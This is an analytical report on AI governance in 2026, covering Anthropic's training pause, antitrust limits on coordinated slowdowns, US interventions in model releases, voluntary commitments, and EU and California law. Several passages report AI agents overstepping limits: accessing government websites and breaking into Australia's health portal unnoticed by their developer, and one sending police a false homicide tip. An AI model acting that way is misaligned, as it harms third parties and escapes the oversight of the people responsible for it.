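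Others think it matters more which company builds advanced AI first. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) supposes that a fast transition to advanced AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic leads it, and 60% if another company does. If so, Anthropic dropping out would lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. But the argument depends on nobody else slowing down in response, and on Anthropic being the safer developer, which every company in the race can believe of itself.

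### How much time the delay buys

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the estimate assumes Anthropic's other research and development continues. Researchers can keep improving their methods during the six-week delay, so the January run may start from a better design than a November run would. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect on capabilities.

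The 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic kept it up, because it would apply to each new model while AI is speeding up AI research. Amodei compares a waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The table gives estimates for his experiment and for the longer wait he wants the law to require. The first two columns of results come from Lifland, and the last comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which used the same group's model.

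| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

These are uncertain forecasts about systems that nobody has built. Lifland also assumes, generously, that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Even so, the resulting figures fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. Gould and Bostock explain that research would continue with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly weaker than the new one.

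Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial". A delay of that length can matter a lot to Anthropic's position in the race even if it hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives. Starting late mostly sets back Anthropic, while its competitors keep working.

### What a short delay can still achieve

The estimate of two to three days doesn't account for what Anthropic says it will do with the time, including protecting the model's weights. A thief could strip the safeguards from stolen weights as easily as from published ones. If six weeks of work made theft much harder, the pause could prevent serious harm even if it barely delayed the model's arrival.

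In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, distinguishes three things: restraint in building more capable AI, progress in making it safe, and the ability to judge how risky it is. Restraint is worth more if a company uses the time to improve the other two. Anthropic has said what it wants to improve, but it will decide for itself in January whether it has improved enough.

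The other aim is to set an example, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". He says he asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies soon become interested in the practice. Training delays could spread in a similar way. According to Lotz, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence on the same day as Amodei's essay. But OpenAI had already delayed training in September, so it was not simply following Anthropic.

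In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that by leading the race to superintelligence, Anthropic encourages other companies to race, and not only to copy its safety practices. He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers those practices badly inadequate. Amodei accepts that a company can set an example without leading, although he thinks it works less well. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and notes that the company proposing to slow the race is currently winning it.

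The delay also has to be real to serve as an example. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next six weeks on later stages of training anyway. A third replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. The evaluators now working at Anthropic should be able to determine whether the pause is real, if they can see how the company uses its computers and are free to publish what they learn.

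### Earlier promises to hold back

AI companies have been promising to hold back since at least 2018, when OpenAI said in its Charter that it would stop competing with a careful rival that was close to AGI and help it instead. In the example above, keeping that promise would end the race by merging the two sides. It would also remove the fear of losing, as long as OpenAI trusted the rival to share what it built.

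By late 2026 the typical trigger in OpenAI's Charter, probable success within two years, no longer looked remote, given what Hassabis and Brockman were saying about AGI. Yet there is no public sign that OpenAI has ever offered to stop competing with anyone. Its promise to do so was weakest in the situation it was written for, because OpenAI would have had to decide that a rival such as Anthropic was both ahead and trustworthy while investors were paying for OpenAI to win.

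Safety frameworks were supposed to be more precise. In them, companies publish which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic said it would stop training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published that December, barred further development of any model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

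Experts broadly supported such rules. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues sent 50 proposed practices for AGI companies to 92 experts from the companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. Nearly all respondents (98%) agreed that companies should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities and let outsiders audit their models. Most also agreed that a company should pause development if it found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The survey is useful mainly as history, because it asked what companies should do but not whether they should still do it if a competitor refused.

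Competition has since led companies to rewrite their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly announce the adjustment. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop unilaterally whenever its safety measures fell behind. *Time* reported that under the new version Anthropic would consider a delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told the magazine that stopping while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone.

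These exceptions respond to a real problem, but they differ from Irving's conditional pause. A company following his plan would stop first and resume if nobody joined it. Under the revised frameworks, a company can cite its competitors as a reason never to stop. If every company does this, nobody will find out whether the others would have followed one that stopped. Anthropic's delay is an improvement in this respect, because the company did not wait for OpenAI to agree to anything.

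### How competition law affects a joint slowdown

An agreement among the companies to slow down together might be better for everyone, but it could violate competition law, which exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat agreements between rivals to fix prices or limit output as illegal almost automatically. Customers who lose money from such agreements can sue for three times their losses.

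US authorities have acted before against an alleged agreement to hold back technology. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for allegedly agreeing to delay pollution-reducing equipment. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI developers that agreed to slow down would have a much better motive, but that might not protect them from liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because low bids led to unsafe buildings. The court held that it was up to Congress to decide whether competition was too dangerous in a particular industry.

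A court might still view more favorably a short, narrow agreement not to train models above a certain level until the companies had fixed a specific safety problem. The companies could argue that the agreement improved their products rather than just reducing competition. But few lawyers would promise that this argument would succeed, and the companies would have to take the legal risk before knowing whether it would.

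A safer option is for each company to decide on its own to slow down and explain why in public, although telling competitors "we will stop if you will" could look like an invitation to make an illegal agreement. The two essays of November 30 do not show that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed on anything, since companies often respond to the same events at the same time. Rivals can usually share safety research and develop common tests. They can also lobby together for a law that slows them all down, because US law protects joint petitions to the government.

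Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. Congress could exempt safety agreements that a public agency had approved, or impose the limit itself. The second option seems better for the public, because an exemption would let the companies choose the terms, and they might agree on limits that also kept smaller competitors out.

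### Employees who leave and employees who stay

Employees can pressure a company without waiting for its competitors or Congress to act. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) reports that he thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, and that public attention to AI risk rose sharply afterwards. It also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, although he considered current models low-risk.

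On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further and urged everyone who prioritised safety to leave the frontier companies. By then David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

Many who stayed had similar worries. Axios reported on November 24, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a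 model inside the company does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back. Amodei announced the delay six days after the report. Anthropic may well have decided on it before the report appeared, so the timing doesn't show that employees forced the decision.

In *Against SURA* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues against the view that companies and employees should "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", which he calls SURA. Like his opponents, he would prefer a global pause, but if governments can't agree on one, he wants the most careful companies to be in front. They could then pause together for as long as their lead lasted and use the time for alignment research on very advanced systems. If safety-minded employees had all resigned, the leading companies would be less likely to pause and worse at using the time if they did.

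Alexander's critics doubt that the companies would ever use their lead this way. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin argues that the plan is in practice the same as that of people who openly want America to dominate AI, since both involve building dangerous systems as fast as possible so that the right people have them first. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that resigning and raising the alarm works. The attention Coxon received partly supports him, but it may fade, and each further resignation will probably attract less.

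Whether an employee should stay or quit may depend on their job. Someone who makes models more capable speeds up the race by staying, and losing them would hurt the company. Someone who secures model weights or checks whether agents have escaped may do more good by staying, especially since outside reviewers such as METR depend on people like them. Employees also have more power when they act together. In 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to leave as a group to bring back a chief executive, and the staff of an AI company could make the same threat over a training run.

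## How the United States government intervened in model releases in 2026

A government can stop an AI company even when the company's employees and competitors cannot. In 2026 the Trump administration tried to remove Anthropic's models from federal agencies, forced the company to withdraw two models worldwide and persuaded OpenAI to release one of its models in stages. Congress passed no new law for these actions. Officials either used powers that Congress had granted for other purposes or asked for voluntary cooperation.

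| Date in 2026 | Action | Legal power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–March | Defense Department names Anthropic a supply chain risk | Two procurement laws | Courts overturn one designation and uphold the other |
| June 2 | Trump orders agencies to design a scheme for early access to models | President's authority over agencies | Voluntary framework, still secret |
| June 12 | Commerce Department restricts foreigners' use of Anthropic's models | Export controls | Anthropic withdraws two models until July 1 |
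| June 26 | Government asks OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 | None, only a request | Government clears a wide release by July 8 |
| September 29 | Companies sign a safety commitment at the White House | None | Companies hire their own auditors |
| Summer–autumn | Federal Trade Commission investigates OpenAI and Anthropic | Consumer protection law | Inquiries continue |

### The dispute over military use of Claude

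US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that surveillance laws were written without AI in mind.

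On February 24 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do business with the company.

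The department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. The older law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"* reports that in March Judge Rita Lin suspended the designation under that law, along with Trump's ban. She ruled against the government on August 27, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, largely because of what the company had told the press. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, although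 the department was free to choose another supplier.

The second law, from 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" will "manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. On September 25, two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the designation under this law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and the majority noted that these restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing things government users requested. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also thought the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

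Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the 2018 law to target sabotage and deception, not a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its own terms. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so both rulings can stand. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

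Neither designation prevented Anthropic from selling Claude to the public, but both showed other developers what might happen if they refused the government. Anthropic argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). That may be an overstatement, because the secretary must still show a risk and explain why milder measures would not work. But every major US developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reasoning could apply to any of them.

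### The June executive order

Trump's order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), deals with models that are unusually good at hacking. It requires agencies to develop a classified test of this ability and has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are "covered frontier models". It also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers.

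Suppose a company has built a model that testers think could help someone break into hospital networks. Under the framework, the company could ask the government whether the model is covered. If it is, the company could give the government access for up to 30 days. The two would then choose "trusted partners" to receive it next, perhaps security firms and a few large hospitals. The 30 days end when those partners get the model, so the public might wait much longer. Meanwhile, the hospitals could fix the weaknesses the model finds.

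Nothing in the order would stop the company from releasing the model to everyone immediately. The section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, the government kept a model off the market by other means.

### How an export control became a release ban

American companies need a licence from the Commerce Department to send certain goods, software and technology abroad. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. Commerce can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual rules on public consultation and court review.

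On June 12 Commerce used these powers against two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. According to *The Captured Exception*, an essay on a personal blog, Anthropic had no realistic way to check each user's nationality in real time. It therefore switched the models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the control did not cover. They came back on July 1.

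An export control works as a release licence when a company cannot separate its foreign customers from its domestic ones. If the Commerce Department forbids the foreign sales, the company cannot sell to anyone until the department lifts the ban. This would be less effective against a machine tool, whose maker knows who its customers are, than against a chatbot with millions of users.

Anthropic might have had a good legal argument against the order. Commerce had earlier advised companies that letting someone use software over the internet was generally not an export, because the user never receives a copy. But a lawsuit would probably have taken much longer than 19 days, and an early loss could have made negotiations harder.

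Export controls are a poor tool for open weights because they generally don't cover software that its developer has published for anyone to download. The Commerce Department may therefore have the least power over the models that are hardest to recall. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still help after publication, but only if the government applies them at the right chokepoints.

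### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6. On June 26 it said that, at the government's request, it would first release the model to a small group of trusted partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to the limits but did not want the government to control access this way permanently. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

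The GPT-5.6 delay helps explain the action against Anthropic. The day after that action, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that officials were continuing their feud with Anthropic and were not really alarmed by Fable 5. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, thought the GPT-5.6 delay settled whether the government was singling Anthropic out. OpenAI had no such feud with the administration, so general worry about hacking more likely explains the delay of its model. The feud could still explain why Anthropic received an order and OpenAI a request.

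### Does a licensing system exist in practice?

In *The Many Open Questions*, published in the legal publication *Lawfare*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, described what had emerged by October as a "de facto" licensing system (Conner, 2026). He gave his reasoning in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the government now decides what standards a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it. He accepts that no single step created a licence. In his view, the use of export controls against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, so a later request did not need to make an explicit threat.

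Trump's opponents share this complaint with the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favours markets, whose commentary *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion in June. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains why companies might join even without a threat. The benchmark is classified, so a developer has to approach the government to find out whether its model is covered, and early access for trusted partners can become a commercial advantage.

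Section 3(c) of the order seems to contradict Conner, but it provides only that "nothing in this section" authorises compulsory licensing. Section 5 leaves the agencies' other legal powers intact, and Commerce already had its export controls. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. Anthropic therefore could not have used the disclaimer to get its models back, even though the ban closely resembled what Trump had disclaimed ten days earlier.

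Just Security, a legal website, argued that any attempt at mandatory licensing without a plausible basis in statute would quickly fail in court. That may be true of an open attempt to require licenses. But export controls have a statutory basis, and when a company agrees to a government request, there is no order for a judge to overturn.

| | Ordinary release licence | Executive order | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
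|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company get permission first? | Yes | No | No, the ban came after release | Not by law, but it waited |
| Can the government punish a refusal? | Yes | No | Yes | Not for the refusal itself |
| Can developers read the standard? | Usually | No, the benchmark is classified | No | No |
| Can the company appeal? | Usually | Nothing to appeal | Only on narrow grounds | Nothing to appeal |

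On this comparison, Conner is right about the effect, but "licensing" implies more certainty than developers had in 2026. A company with a licence normally knows what it had to prove and can rely on the decision. Developers had much of the burden of licensing without that certainty. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter called the arrangement a "shadow AI policy". The evidence is limited to two releases within two weeks in June, which is not enough to show that the government will intervene every time.

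It is hard to know what has happened since, because the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. Conner's open questions include which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Several senators have written to ask for information, and *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) announced that the campaign group Protect Democracy was suing to get it. In early November, *The Information* reported that the administration was still refusing to provide it.

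The NSA has good reason to hide its test questions, because a developer could train a model to do badly on them. That doesn't justify hiding who decides, how long they have or what a developer can do if it disagrees. Conner points out that an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a new model and refuse it to the other. He has no evidence that this has happened, but the public couldn't reliably find out under the current rules.

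### The White House commitment of September 29

By September the companies were designing their own rules. At a White House lunch on September 29, Trump and executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment. According to Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, the roughly 20 guests included Dario Amodei, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Their attendance does not prove that each of them signed.

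The text encourages companies to put internal controls on training, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions, and hire an outside auditor who reports to an independent committee. Zuckerberg explained that the committee would be each company's own board. No public authority receives the reports. At SpaceX, which owns xAI, the auditor would therefore report to directors whom Musk can replace.

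The commitment seems to carry no penalty. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, mentioned "consequences" for companies that broke it but did not say what those consequences would be. Trump said the Justice Department and the FBI would handle regulatory problems, but skipping an audit is not a crime, so they could not prosecute a company for it.

*AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the White House commitment as part of a wider attempt by AI companies to govern themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk are working on different versions of self-governance. Another part would be the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hope to launch by early 2027. Görgen reports that this body would decide how companies should report incidents. In October, it was unclear whether the White House commitment would absorb the body.

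Trump called the commitment "a form of protection" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Supporters can argue more persuasively that developers understand their models better than any agency does and can change a test within days of discovering a new danger, whereas Congress has yet to pass a law. They can also argue that an outside auditor might have caught the warning signs that OpenAI's leaders missed before the attack on Hugging Face, and that self-regulation limits the government's leverage. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration that vets models before release could demand concessions in return, including over what the models say.

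Görgen replies that the government has given authority to the same companies that failed to contain their own agents. OpenAI's agents also accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the US securities regulator in mid-2026, and OpenAI did not notice until researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered it. OpenAI learned in August that an agent had broken into the portal of Australia's public health system, but did not tell the Australian government until September 10. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, concludes that voluntary reporting has proved insufficient and wants mandatory reporting and investigators who can examine serious incidents.

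The critics are more convincing on this point. Companies can't report intrusions they don't notice, and they have obvious reasons to delay reporting the rest. The White House seems to have had doubts too. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide and had improperly interacted with government websites. The White House then told AI companies that reporting security incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional". It is unclear which federal law makes this compulsory.

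### Consumer law and the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, does have clear legal powers. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation that began in the summer. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. It has not publicly accused either company of breaking the law in these inquiries. Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and might lead it to change how it designs its models.

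The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A statement is deceptive if it would probably mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. If a company advertised that it monitors all its agents but monitored only half of them, the FTC could call this deceptive without deciding how dangerous the agents are or whether the company has built AGI.

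This gives the White House commitment a little more force than its signatories may have intended. A company that falsely tells customers it has followed the commitment may have deceived them. The drawback is that a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. The FTC also usually acts after the harm has occurred, and it generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair practice unless the company has violated a specific rule or an earlier order. Its main tool is an order that sets conditions for future conduct, often for 20 years. Breaking such an order can be expensive. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated an earlier order on privacy.

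### Licensing by statute

Congress could replace these improvised measures with a licensing law. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the June order set up much of what a good system would need but should have been mandatory. Anthropic also believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president.

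The strongest argument for a statute is that the government already blocks releases, and a law could force it to publish its standards, give reasons and decide by a deadline. The developer of the hospital model could then plan for a 30-day wait, and it could sue if officials refused permission because they disliked its politics.

The strongest argument against licensing is that it would make the government's leverage permanent. Courts often defer to the executive on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did in Anthropic's case, so the right to sue may offer less protection than it seems to. RANE, which analyses geopolitical risk, also warns that restrictions could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. It is uncertain whether model weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends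 building protections for speech into any licensing system either way.

A licence that applied only at release would also not cover dangerous internal tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should instead cover large AI developers as organisations, regardless of which models they build or how people use them. Such a law could cover those tests, but it might not cover a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model.

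### Independent auditors

Auditors could check companies without giving an agency a veto over releases. A specialist auditing group can pay more than a government can to hire people who understand the models, and it has less reason than a president to care what a chatbot says about politics. METR's reviews of Anthropic found serious weaknesses in the company's evidence, which suggests that outsiders can be useful even when the company controls what they see.

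The main objection is that an auditor depends on the company it judges. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning about as much from consulting for Enron as from auditing it. In 2002, after Enron collapsed, Congress created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. No such board inspects AI auditors, and they lack the settled standards that accountants have. They would be more useful if a law gave them access to the evidence and stopped companies from dismissing them for an unwelcome report. Under the White House commitment, a company can apparently choose its auditor and keep the findings to itself.

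### Public ownership or a state-led project

Some people would go further and have the government build AGI itself or take over the companies trying to build it. A public project would not have to earn revenue or beat American competitors to market, so it could wait six months for better safeguards without fear of losing investors. It could also guard its model weights as closely as a weapons laboratory guards its designs. If AGI is going to be as powerful as its developers expect, there is a good argument that elected governments should control it.

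But a government that owned the only frontier model would be its developer, main customer and regulator. When the Defense Department asked for "all lawful uses" of Claude, Anthropic could refuse and go to court, which would be much harder for the staff of a government laboratory. A national project would also not stop the race between countries, and might intensify it if China treated the project as a military programme.

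The president probably could not create such a project by seizing the companies. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no power to take over steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. Buying control would also be difficult. The government could buy every Class A share in Anthropic and still have no more than 49.9% of the general votes.

Altman has suggested a much smaller form of public ownership, in which a government fund would hold 5% of OpenAI. VandeHei and Allen note that the plan is preliminary and would probably need approval from Congress. At the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI was reportedly seeking, the stake would be worth about $62 billion. It would not let the government choose any directors, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints them. It would also give the government a financial interest in approving OpenAI's next model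 and delaying Anthropic's.

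## European and Californian law: rules for uses and rules for developers

The European Union and California wrote general rules in advance, whereas US officials in 2026 decided model by model what developers could release. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on companies that sell or use AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring, and separate duties on companies that build general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and go into many products. California's SB 53, from 2025, covers only developers of the largest models.

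### A hiring tool under the AI Act

Suppose a firm sells software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. The Act classes recruitment as a high-risk use, so before selling the tool the firm must assess its risks, check the training data for bias, document how the tool works and design it so that a person can overrule it. The firm can usually certify its own compliance. An employer that buys the tool must put a competent person in charge of it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell candidates about it. A rejected candidate can ask the employer what part the tool played in the decision. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

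None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them through amendments that took effect on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The duties for hiring tools now start on December 2, 2027. Most tools already on the market by then will be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design, so firms have a reason to start selling before that date.

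The delay also gives national governments, which will do most of the enforcement on hiring tools, time to catch up. Gao reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that only eight member states had told the European Commission by March 2026 which authority would be their contact point, although the deadline was August 2025.

Rules for uses work best when a product has a known purpose, but a general chatbot has no single purpose. If an employer sets one up to rank job applicants, the EU's AI Act can treat the employer as the provider of a high-risk system, because the employer gave the chatbot that purpose. The employer would then have to answer questions about training data that only the chatbot's developer can answer.

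### A frontier model under the same Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal dealt almost entirely with uses. Lawmakers added the rules for models during the negotiations, as chatbots became popular. Developers of general-purpose models must now keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers who publish their weights under a free licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

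The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations (individual calculations such as multiplications). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross this threshold, but it can argue that the model poses no such risk. It must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

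| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on some uses, such as reading employees' emotions at work |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| December 2, 2026 | New bans on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material |
| August 2, 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
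| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules for hiring tools and other stand-alone systems |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules for AI built into regulated products |

A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains in more detail how developers can comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety and security chapter, developers of systemic-risk models write a safety framework, send a report on each model to the AI Office (the Commission department that supervises them), and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

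Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it meets the Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

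Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI reportedly took in about $13 billion in 2025, so a 3% fine would be about $390 million. The amendments also gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

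The AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such developers, had found the office very cooperative until then. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, but it does not appear to have fined any model developer by early December.

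Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, wants the office to be more active. According to 高, he complained that the EU learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post. The incident happened weeks before the Commission could enforce the rules, but OpenAI already had to follow them, if they covered that model at all.

Suppose testers think a model could help someone break into hospital networks. The developer would have to assess that danger before selling the model in Europe, and under the Code it would tell the AI Office what it found. But it would not need the office's permission to sell the model. The office could order the developer to restrict or withdraw it, but a unit of 36 people would have to understand the danger quickly enough to act before attackers could use the model.

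### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, better known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting their affiliates, are "large frontier developers" and have more duties.

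| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large frontier developers |
| Publish a report when releasing a new frontier model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones |
| Send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months | Large frontier developers |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | All frontier developers |
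| Not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers | All frontier developers |
| Run an anonymous internal channel for such reports | Large frontier developers |

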